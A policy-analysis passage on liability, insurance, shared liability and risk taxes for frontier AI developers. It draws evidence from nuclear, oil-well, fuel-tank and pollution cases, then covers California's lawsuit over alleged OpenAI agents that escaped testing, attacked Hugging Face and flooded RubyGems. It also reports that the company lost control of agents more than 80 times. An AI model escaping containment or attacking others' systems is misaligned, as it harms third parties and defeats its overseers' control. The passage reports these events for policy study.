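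The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for Congress, describes two layers of money. The owner must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If damages exceed that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With a possible 5% surcharge, the two layers provide about $16.3 billion for one accident. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so victims of a very large accident might wait more than six years for the full amount. Congress would decide whether to pay for anything above the limit, and the Act doesn't specify a source for that money.

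The private layer of insurance is cheap. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22% of the cover. No accident has used up this layer. Insurers have paid about $71 million for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which led to the most claims so far.

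Trout would apply this model to AI by requiring developers to insure against strict liability for catastrophes and near misses. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue the developer but not its customers or suppliers. Insurers could then put all their capacity into the developer's policy instead of spreading it over many companies that might face claims for the same event.

In 2024, Trout suggested capping liability at $200 billion, well above what developers could then pay themselves. Without a cap, premiums might be prohibitive, and Trout doubts that a much higher cap would make developers more careful, although it might lead them to build fewer models. But the right cap depends on how much care costs, and the example developer would still skip care with $200 billion of cover. Developers have also grown since 2024. Anthropic's cash and the proceeds of its share sale now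 total about $203 billion, so a $200 billion cap could protect it from claims it might be able to pay.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act argue that its limit on liability subsidises nuclear power by sparing owners the cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that the Act gives victims a secure source of compensation, may pay them faster than ordinary lawsuits would, and has cost taxpayers little. The Congressional Research Service reports both views and compares the limit with damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where three reactors released radiation. Damages to the public there have exceeded $90 billion, while the American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

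Taxpayers have paid little, but a free guarantee against a rare disaster is valuable even in years when nobody uses it, just as fire insurance is valuable to a homeowner whose house doesn't burn down.

The size of the subsidy also depends on what companies would pay without a cap. Suppose the law limited the example developer's liability for a $1 trillion catastrophe to $16.3 billion. If the developer were careful, the expected harm would be $1 billion a year, and it would expect to pay $16.3 million of that. Without the cap it would expect to pay $50 million, because it has only $50 billion in assets. The cap would save it about $34 million a year. It couldn't pay for the remaining $950 million of expected harm even without a cap. For a company with $1 billion in assets, a $16.3 billion cap with compulsory insurance would increase the money available to victims.

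### When do insurers make their customers safer?

Insurers can inspect customers, refuse to cover them, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules, but they can also make matters worse. Trout describes cyber insurers who hired lawyers to keep damaging evidence confidential, which reduced their customers' liability without making anyone safer. Trout prefers strict liability because companies then gain less by hiding evidence of carelessness.

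In Trout's analysis, insurance does the most good where a company would otherwise take far too little care. Companies are seldom that careless about accidents that mainly hurt customers, because customers can take their business elsewhere. Shavell also finds that requiring insurance tends to do more harm than good in these cases, provided customers know the risk. People living near a laboratory that releases a pathogen cannot influence it the way customers can.

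Trout finds that a lack of money is less of a problem for AI developers than the race for customers, founders' overconfidence and the weak incentive to pay for safety research that competitors could copy. An insurer isn't in that race and must pay if a developer's optimism proves wrong. It also works harder when a single policy could cause it a serious loss, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get much more attention.

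A broad mandate for modest policies, say $100 million, would do little, because many insurers would compete for the business, keep their prices low and wait for claims to reveal the risks. Trout would instead require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks, with no exclusions for threats such as biological weapons. Developers couldn't use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would have the same incentives as the developer.

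No insurer is likely to offer such a policy alone. Trout wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers, and to threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers don't. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and would benefit directly from preventing accidents. If it were the only insurer, it would also have more reason to fund research, since no competitor could profit from the results.

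But the premium on a $2 billion policy gives developers little incentive to take care. The example developer's fair premium would be $2 million higher if it skipped care. Even if the premium were 10% of the cover, or $200 million, free insurance wouldn't make up for the $500 million that careful developers lose by taking care. Nuclear insurers face the same limit. Their engineers inspect power stations and adjust premiums to what they find, but free insurance would save the average single-reactor site only $1.1 million a year.

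Refusing to insure a developer would be a much stronger threat. If the law required cover and only one insurer offered it, a developer that failed an inspection would have to stop operating. The insurer would in effect be a licensing authority, with enough power to make a developer spend $500 million on care. But it might demand too much care, or too little if the developers that owned it preferred to keep standards low. Trout sees a particular danger under a negligence rule, where courts often judge care by what the industry normally does. An insurer that covered the whole industry could then limit its payouts by keeping the normal standard low.

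Insurers have a mixed record with new catastrophes. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but business interruption insurers hadn't expected long lockdowns and suffered heavy losses. Trout concludes that insurers can price dangers they have thought of, even when data are scarce, but do badly with those they haven't. Trout has an interest in the subject as an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, although the company didn't fund the study.

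### Making rivals pay

The second layer of nuclear insurance makes reactor owners pay for one another's accidents. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a similar rule for AI, but without the low limit on what each company pays. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, the other frontier developers would have to pay the remaining damages. The proposal is based on state funds that make insurance companies cover the unpaid claims of an insurer that fails.

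Suppose five companies identical to the example developer shared liability in this way. After a $1 trillion catastrophe, all five would lose their $50 billion, and victims would receive $250 billion instead of $50 billion. The company that caused the catastrophe would lose no more than before, so the rule gives it no new direct reason to take care. But its carelessness would now cost the other four an average of $50 million a year each, or $200 million in total, so they would have a reason to inspect it, press it to improve or help pay for its precautions.

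The five companies would still have only $250 million a year at stake between them, half the cost of the care. With ten such companies, the total would be $500 million, just enough to make the care worthwhile if they could act together.

Shared liability would do more to encourage precautions that every company can copy. Suppose a method of detecting dangerous behaviour in AI systems costs $100 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000 at every company that uses it. Under ordinary liability, the method would be worth $50 million a year to its developer. With five companies sharing liability, it would be worth $250 million a year to the developer if the other four were given it too, because the developer would lose everything in a catastrophe at any of the five. For this reason, Friedman expects companies to share safety tools and agree on outside audits.

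Such cooperation has some precedent. After Three Mile Island, nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Trout cites a case in which the institute's warnings went unheeded, so it took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, which led to the dismissal of two top executives. But most utilities weren't competing for the same customers. Large law firms, Friedman's example, are closer to AI developers because they compete and still insure one another through mutuals, although a lawyer's mistake can't bankrupt the whole profession.

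Companies may leave the monitoring to others. If inspecting one developer cost $80 million a year and saved each of its four rivals $50 million, no rival would pay for the inspection alone, although together they would save $200 million. A compulsory mutual could collect $20 million from each rival to cover the cost. It would also need access to models, staff and test results that developers normally keep from competitors.

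Developers that agreed to delay their models for testing could also use the delay to keep prices high, and an outsider would find it hard to tell a safety agreement from collusion. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be lawful already but suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to remove doubt. A safer version would exempt only agreements that a public authority had reviewed.

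The rule would also give established companies a reason to keep newcomers out. A start-up with $1 billion could cause a catastrophe that cost each of the five companies $50 billion, but it could pay little toward a catastrophe that one of them caused. The five might press for safety standards that only a large company could afford. Some of those standards would be justified, but the five would also profit from ones that weren't.

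Friedman would divide the bill by charging riskier companies more, using a formula that might include computing power, the number of a model's parameters (its weights) and revenue from AI. These factors mostly measure size, so a developer that ran every safety test would owe as much as an equally large one that ran none. A company that matched its rivals' models with less computation could owe less.

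Friedman's rule would normally apply only after the responsible company had lost everything. If the other companies had to help pay sooner, say after it had paid $20 billion, the example developer would spend at most $20 million on care under strict liability instead of $50 million. Friedman considers earlier help anyway because a failing developer might be close to an important safety discovery, or might sell its technology to someone less careful. The other companies could lend it the money instead of giving it.

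The pool might also lose value just when victims needed it, because a catastrophe that destroyed public trust in AI would reduce the value of every company in the industry. If the other four companies lost half their reachable assets before paying, the victims in the example would receive $150 billion instead of $250 billion.

### A yearly charge for expected harm

The state could insure risks that companies can't. In a 2024 paper, Trout proposes a compulsory programme in which developers of large models pay the government a risk-based fee for each training run, and the government covers disasters. Trout argues that governments already bear much of this risk, because they can't credibly refuse to help disaster victims, so they may as well charge for it.

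The government charged nuclear operators for protection too, but at a fixed rate per unit of a plant's maximum power. Trout points out that an owner could lower that fee only by designing a smaller plant, not by running it more carefully. A fee based only on training computation would have the same fault. Trout's fee would at least adjust computation for improvements in algorithms, so a rival that matched an older model with fewer operations wouldn't automatically pay less.

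The fee doesn't depend on the government being able to pay for the catastrophe. Trout also describes it as a Pigouvian tax, which is a tax on the harm that developers risk causing others. The state could collect it without promising any insurance, and it would work even for the risk of human extinction, which liability can't deter.

A yearly tax equal to expected harm would charge the example developer $1 billion if it is careful and $2 billion if it is careless. The developer can pay either amount from its $20 billion turnover. Like strict liability, the tax would also make the developer pay for the risk that remains after proper care, with the advantages and drawbacks described earlier.

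The tax requires an estimate of that risk. Government officials could make one, but developers know much more about their own models. Trout suggests surveying independent experts, developers and perhaps insurers, using a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own estimate and predict what others will answer, and answers score well if they are more common than respondents predicted. For example, if respondents predicted that 10% of experts would choose "more than 1 in 1,000" and 20% did, those experts would score well. Answering honestly is the best strategy for anyone who expects most others to be honest and has no other reason to lie.

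Developers also have a financial reason to give low answers. If the tax followed the average of 100 answers, the example developer could lower the average by 1% and save $10 million a year by answering zero instead of 1 in 1,000. The reward for honesty would have to be larger than that. Trout's other solution is to leave out a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Developers could still agree to give low answers for one another, so Trout also wants heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers.

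Honest experts may still disagree widely. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of causing an extinction-level event, and a tenth put the chance at 25% or more. A tax based on the second estimate would be five times as high. Even a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would add the $80 billion calculated earlier to the example developer's tax. That is four times its turnover, so the tax would amount to a ban.

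For deterrence, experts need to estimate how much difference care makes. If their estimate is less than half the true difference, the example developer would skip care. Trout's sample question is about how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computation, so the answer can't distinguish a developer that takes care from one that doesn't. The government would need to set each developer's fee using inspections or test results.

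If inspectors caught the developer skipping the tests only a quarter of the time, skipping them would raise its average tax by $250 million, too little to deter it. One solution is to charge everyone the careless rate and refund $1 billion to developers that prove to an outside auditor that they took care. A developer that skipped the tests would then pay the full $2 billion without anyone having to catch it, unless it deceived the auditor into approving the refund. It would profit on average from trying if it had more than a 50% chance of success and faced no further penalty.

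## What do other dangerous industries show about penalties and care?

Leaks and violations are common enough at oil wells, chemical plants, paper mills and petrol stations for economists to study them statistically. The best studies compare firms affected by a change in the law with similar firms that weren't, because accident rates can rise or fall for many other reasons.

### Shielding parent companies

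In theory, a firm takes less care when the law puts less of its owners' wealth at stake. The 1998 US Supreme Court ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* created a good test of this. Under the federal Superfund law, the owners and operators of toxic sites must pay to clean them up, at an average cost of $43 million. When a subsidiary couldn't pay, courts in some regions had charged its parent company if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. The Supreme Court rejected that approach, so parents would usually owe nothing unless they had run the polluting plant themselves or abused the corporate form.

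*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants in regions where the ruling gave parents new protection with plants in regions where parents already had it. The data cover 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each, from 1994 to 2003. In the five years after the ruling, plants with newly protected parents released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground. They also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment hardly changed, so the plants probably polluted more because they took less care, not because they produced more.

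Other results fit the theory. Akey and Appel found that the increase was concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances, and that plants without a parent company showed no increase. Subsidiaries also became about one percentage point more likely to have a high-risk credit score, compared with an average of 4.3%. Parents may have left less money in their subsidiaries once the ruling made a subsidiary's bankruptcy cheaper for the parent.

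The study relies on plants' own pollution reports, although a federal audit found that their figures were within 3% of the auditors' for most industries. Nearly 85% of the observations showed no ground pollution, which makes a percentage change harder to interpret, but the effect was similar among plants that were already polluting the ground before the ruling.

An increase of 5% to 9% is modest, perhaps because other laws still regulated waste at working plants and each subsidiary still had its own assets to lose. We can't infer from it how a company would behave if it could pay for only a twentieth of the harm, like the example developer. Some polluters have come closer to that position. The government made Superfund claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a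 fraction of each claim.

Alberini and Austin (2002), as cited by Akey and Appel, found that strict liability is associated with fewer environmental accidents. This is weaker evidence than evidence from a court ruling, which polluters didn't choose, because states that adopted strict liability may also have been tougher on polluters in other ways.

### Bonds for Texas oil wells

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it so that it doesn't leak methane or contaminate groundwater. If the operator goes out of business first, the unplugged well becomes an "orphan" and the state may have to pay. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all operators to post a bond or similar guarantee to cover the plugging if they didn't do it. Insurers set their prices based on a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage, according to the American Economic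 Association's *Risky business* (2019).

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effects by using the way Texas phased it in. Each operator had to comply when its yearly licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so operators couldn't choose to go last. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of firms that already had bonds with that of firms whose renewals hadn't yet come up. For environmental damage, Boomhower compared the periods before and after the change.

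Many small firms left the industry. Among operators that had been producing since before 1997, 28% of the smallest fifth left in the year the rule took effect, up from about 17% the year before. Only 7% of the largest fifth left in either year. Small firms' output fell by about 5%, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

The environmental improvements were large. Boomhower found that departing firms left 65% fewer orphan wells per lease they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 25%, and by more among small firms. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig.

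The evidence on blowouts is the least certain, because the records couldn't be matched reliably to individual firms and something else might have changed across Texas at the same time. Using neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison reduces the estimated fall in blowouts to 51%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 97%. Texas's other new drilling rules in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural and probably don't explain the improvement.

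Even so, the bonds didn't end the problem. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reported a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells in April. One likely reason is that the bonds were too small. When the rule began, an operator with 100 or more wells could cover them all with a single $250,000 bond, or at most $2,500 a well, while plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000.

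Another reason may be that large companies sell old wells to operators with less to lose. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8% changed operators in a typical year, and the less valuable ones tended to go to smaller firms. NBER's summary of the study, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that idle wells that had been sold were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later.

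Sellers may have chosen to sell the wells that were hardest to plug, so the sale itself may not explain the whole difference. Some sales also make economic sense, because a small firm with low costs can keep a weak well producing for longer. But a bond that is too small lets the seller pass the liability to a buyer who will never pay it.

### Insurance for underground fuel tanks

Steel fuel tanks under petrol stations rust and leak into the groundwater, and cleaning up a serious leak can cost more than a small station will ever earn. Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners to have $1 million of coverage for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide it, financed mainly by fuel taxes. Owners typically paid only about $100 a year per tank, however likely the tank was to leak.

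Michigan's state fund for cleaning up leaks from fuel tanks ran out of money, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, and Indiana's continued without major changes. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared the three states over 14 years, using records of about 236,000 tanks. After Michigan switched to private insurance, the proportion of its tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to the other two states. The switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved around $400 million in cleanup costs.

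The private insurers charged far more for tanks that were likely to leak. The table shows what three of them charged in 1997 for typical stations with three tanks. A state fund would have charged each station about $300.

| Tanks | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed 1997, fibreglass | $1,350 | $825 | $1,320 |
| Installed 1991, coated steel | $1,500 | $1,250 | $1,320 |
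| Installed 1985, bare steel with rust protection | $3,500 | $1,500 | $2,563 |
| Installed 1975, bare steel without rust protection | Refused | $3,800 | $5,610 |

These differences were large enough to affect what owners bought. At one insurer's 2004 prices, a double-walled tank cost at most $3,000 more than a single-walled one and saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, after discounting future savings. Owners with private insurance closed or replaced risky tanks sooner.

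Privately insured owners might hide leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely, because owners who hid a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day and losing their insurance, and state inspectors checked for leaks whenever a tank was removed. But the researchers had no direct figures on unreported leaks. The study also compares two kinds of insurance, not insured owners with uninsured ones. It therefore supports insurance priced by risk, and suggests that flat-price insurance does little for safety.

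In a related article, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) draw on the same history and argue that regulators don't have the staff to check every firm's precautions, but can easily check whether a firm has an insurance policy. The insurer then has a financial reason to inspect the precautions, which is harder.

### Does the size of a fine matter more than its certainty?

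Paper mills provide some of the best evidence on fines, because large mills must report their water pollution every month whether or not an inspector visits. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 American mills from 1988 to 1996. One additional fine reduced violations statewide by about two-thirds in the following year, and other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill.

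The other mills had not been fined, so they must have been reacting to the sign that the regulator was willing to impose fines. Few violations led to any sanction, so a fine against a neighbouring mill gave them new information. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection had much less effect than an extra fine.

The two-thirds reduction started from a low level, since only about 2% of mills were in violation in an average month. Eight of the 23 authorities fined any mill for these violations, so the result depends on a small number of places. After a neighbour was fined, mills' reported compliance was about the same whether or not an inspector was present, which suggests that they weren't hiding violations.

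Earnhart and Friesen (2014), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, point out that the paper mill study's measure of fines combined their size with how often regulators imposed them. They separate the two, using data from 508 large American chemical plants between 1995 and 2001. Where enforcement was already strong, raising either the chance or the size of a sanction reduced pollution, and raising the chance reduced it more. At intermediate levels of enforcement, the results were mixed.

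Where enforcement was weak, raising either one made pollution worse. The suggested explanation is that managers who had complied out of a sense of duty began to consider only the cost of breaking the rule, which was low. The study didn't measure managers' motives, so this is a guess. It also left out most state penalties, which were much smaller than federal ones. On average, the plants discharged only about a third of what their permits allowed, so many of the changes it measured were at plants already obeying the law.

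Other research is divided on whether the certainty or the severity of a penalty deters more. Earnhart and Friesen note that studies of ordinary crime usually find certainty more important, as Becker did, while laboratory experiments have found the opposite. For polluting companies, the evidence favours certainty, provided the penalty is large enough to matter.

The EU's fines on technology companies are far larger, but their effects are harder to measure. Data protection law caps fines at 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, while competition law allows up to 10% of turnover. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and €4.34 billion in 2018 over restrictions on makers of Android phones. The second fine, which a court later reduced slightly, was about 4.5% of the turnover of Google's parent company. In 2023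 Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, which was a record under the data protection law but only about 1% of Meta's turnover.

Both companies have been fined repeatedly. The Commission fined Google again in 2019, in a decision a court later annulled, and fined it €2.95 billion over its advertising business in 2025. The conduct in both later cases began before the 2017 fine, so the repeat fines don't establish that large companies treat fines as a business expense. Regulators can impose fines of billions of euros on the largest technology companies, but this record doesn't show how many violations the fines prevented, partly because EU law applies to all companies at once, which leaves no obvious comparison group.

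### PG&E and TEPCO

In November 2018 a worn hook broke on a nearly century-old power line owned by the utility PG&E in northern California. The resulting Camp Fire killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. California courts can hold utilities strictly liable for fires their equipment starts. PG&E filed for bankruptcy two months after the fire, citing more than $30 billion in possible liabilities from this and earlier fires.

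PG&E settled for $25.5 billion. Insurers, and investors who had bought insurers' claims, received $11 billion, local governments received $1 billion, and a trust for the other victims was due to receive $13.5 billion. Half of the trust's money came as PG&E shares, which gave it about a fifth of the company. This payment in shares was similar to the equity fines Coffee proposed, except that it came after the disaster and left victims dependent on the company's share price. By 2024 the trust was paying about 70% of the value of approved claims.

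In 2015, California's utility regulator imposed a $1.6 billion penalty on PG&E for a 2010 gas pipeline explosion in San Bruno that killed eight people. Neither that penalty nor the prospect of strict liability led PG&E to replace the worn hook on its power line before it broke and started the 2018 Camp Fire. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the fire, and the criminal fine was only about $3.5 million.

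The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, whose reactors melted down after a tsunami in March 2011. Unlike the American Price-Anderson Act, Japanese law put no limit on TEPCO's strict liability, but it required only ¥120 billion of insurance or other security. In 2023 the Japanese government put the total cost of compensation, cleanup and dismantling the plant at ¥23.4 trillion, almost 200 times as much.

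The government kept TEPCO out of bankruptcy. It set up a body to advance money for compensation, and in 2012 it bought ¥1 trillion of shares and took control of the company. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators are repaying the advances over decades, partly through their customers' electricity bills. Taxpayers, customers and competitors have therefore borne much of the cost that the law assigned to TEPCO alone.

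Unlimited liability did not make TEPCO careful enough at Fukushima Daiichi. In 2008 its engineers received a calculation that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, where the reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level. Managers asked for further study and had built no new sea defences when the tsunami struck in 2011. Another company's plant at Onagawa was closer to the earthquake and subject to the same liability law, but it stood on higher ground and shut down safely.

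These two cases are better evidence about who pays than about deterrence, because nobody counts the disasters that liability prevented. They do show that a company can know about a danger, face ruinous liability for it and still delay dealing with it. One possible reason is that the prospect of a government rescue limits what the company expects to lose, which Trout calls charity hazard. PG&E and TEPCO also supplied electricity that millions of people needed, so they could keep operating and earn money to pay victims. An AI developer might lose that income, because its customers could switch to a rival within days.

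### What carries over to AI?

Companies in several industries took more care when they had more of their own money at stake or faced higher premiums for risky equipment, and AI developers would probably do the same. But they can also shift liability as oil companies do, by having a subsidiary or a poorly funded start-up release a risky model. The original developer could keep a copy of the model, whereas an oil company gives up the well it sells. A bonding rule for AI would therefore need to keep the original developer liable after a transfer, or require the new owner to post a bond large enough for the danger.

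The effect of fines on competitors probably applies to AI as well. If paper mills noticed when a regulator fined another mill in the same state, the few companies that train frontier models would certainly notice a fine for one of them. A first serious penalty could make the whole industry more careful, and a long period without penalties could make it less careful.

Insurance is harder to apply to AI. An insurer can see a fuel tank's age and material, and can learn from thousands of past leaks. Nobody has a comparable list of features that make an AI model safe, and experts disagree about which precautions work. Trout expects AI insurers to work as nuclear insurers do, by modelling how an accident might happen instead of relying on past claims. These accident models can guide inspections, but insurers would need much longer to find out whether their premiums were right.

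The rarity of catastrophes is an even greater problem for learning what works. Suppose five companies identical to the example developer all skipped care. If each had an illustrative 2 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, together they would cause one about once a century. If a new penalty made all five take care, the rate would fall to about once in 200 years, and nobody could detect the difference in time to use it. By contrast, Michigan's switch to private insurance prevented thousands of leaks in eight years.

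Driving weak firms out of the market might also work less well for AI than it did for oil drilling in Texas. Larger drillers had better environmental records, but the largest AI developers may not be safer than small ones. A driller that left Texas couldn't take its oil field to another state, while a small AI developer could move abroad and publish its model's weights.

Regulators could still measure smaller failures, such as AI agents escaping from test environments or developers missing required safety tests. If a new rule took effect for different developers on different dates that they couldn't choose, as in Texas, researchers could compare those already covered with those still waiting. But Boomhower compared thousands of drillers, and a study of five or ten AI developers could detect only a very large effect. Researchers would also have to assume that whatever reduces small failures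 reduces the risk of a catastrophe, which may not be true of catastrophes that come without warning.

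## How likely is a negligent developer to be caught, and what can be ordered besides a fine?

A fine deters a developer only if

*detection probability > gain from negligence ÷ fine*

The table applies this to the example developer, which gains an illustrative $500 million by skipping care.

| Fine | Amount | Detection probability above which it deters |
|---|---|---|
| California's and New York's maximum for a first violation | $1 million | None: a certain fine leaves a gain of $499 million |
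| 10% of training cost | $100 million | None: a certain fine leaves $400 million |
| 30% of training cost | $300 million | None: a certain fine leaves $200 million |
| 3% of turnover | $600 million | 83% |
| Twice the gain | $1 billion | 50% |
| 10% of turnover | $2 billion | 25% |
| All reachable assets | $50 billion | 1% |

If a race to release first raised the developer's gain to $2 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover would never deter it, and a fine of 10% would at most cancel that gain.

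The 25% used so far corresponds to a chance of about 63% at each of three steps: finding the violation, proving it and imposing the full fine. Under a very good enforcement system, with chances of 95%, 95% and 90%, the overall chance would still be only 81%, and the EU's maximum fine would narrowly fail to deter this developer.

### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

Nobody knows the detection rate, because undetected violations leave no record. The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

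According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it days later. There had been earlier signs in May and June, when, the state alleges, OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public library of computer code (EconoTimes, *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches*, 2026). RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for several days in May and removed more than 500 packages.

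OpenAI has since told Bonta's office privately that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The California Attorney General alleges that the company won't give details of all the incidents, and that it has answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. One public attack out of 80 isn't a detection rate, since many of the other incidents may have harmed nobody and broken no law. But Hugging Face had server logs to examine, whereas if a developer skips a safety test in private, there is no victim to notice until something goes wrong.

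OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

### What the state is asking for

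The complaint's heading cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) likewise describes claims under consumer protection and nuisance law.

One reason may be that the state had concluded the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law can therefore miss small accidents whose damages a developer could pay, which Weil considers the best warning of large ones.

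SB 53 could still matter to the case. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state can use it against violations of other statutes. The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and SB 53 similarly requires developers to follow their published frameworks.

The state wants $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, EconoTimes reports. The total depends on how the court counts:

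- Counting each of the roughly 700 agents that allegedly attacked Hugging Face would give $1.75 million.
- Counting each of their roughly 17,600 actions would give $44 million.
- It would take 800,000 violations to reach the $2 billion needed to deter the example developer at 25% detection.

Courts have accepted very large numbers of violations in cases about misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 violations. OpenAI could therefore face a larger penalty over the allegation that it misled its users about safety than over the attack itself.

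Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. He may pursue other developers too, since he said in September that his office was "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

Private groups can also look for violations. Four of them, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders but no money. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, which is harder for a campaign group than for a company whose servers an AI agent has attacked.

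### A violation anyone could look for

In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) explains the allegation. In May, OpenAI published the framework SB 53 requires and promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

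OpenAI told Forlini it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, and said that a separate framework, which it published in May, explains how its practices fit the law. But the Midas Project notes that the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, the danger the July attack had made most prominent.

Anyone can easily find this kind of violation by comparing a published promise with the documents released alongside a model. OpenAI could have avoided the allegation by never promising to publish tiers. Punishment is less certain, because only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's fines. The maximum would be $3 million if a court counted one violation per model, or $12 million if it counted each missing category.

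### The European investigations

By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

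A developer that refuses to answer the Commission's questions risks a fine for the refusal alone. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers the tests from which the agents escaped. If they are right, the developer cannot be fined under that law for the escapes, however much evidence the Commission collects.

### Reports, insiders and auditors

SB 53 relies on developers for most of the information about their own conduct. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on putting the law into practice, explains that companies are meant to choose how to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of its contributors have since moved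 to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports, so it reflects close knowledge of both sides but is not completely independent of them.

**Incident reports.** A wider duty to report would help most with incidents that have no outside victim. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would qualify, but the RubyGems uploads might not, since flooding a public library with code doesn't necessarily expose anything confidential.

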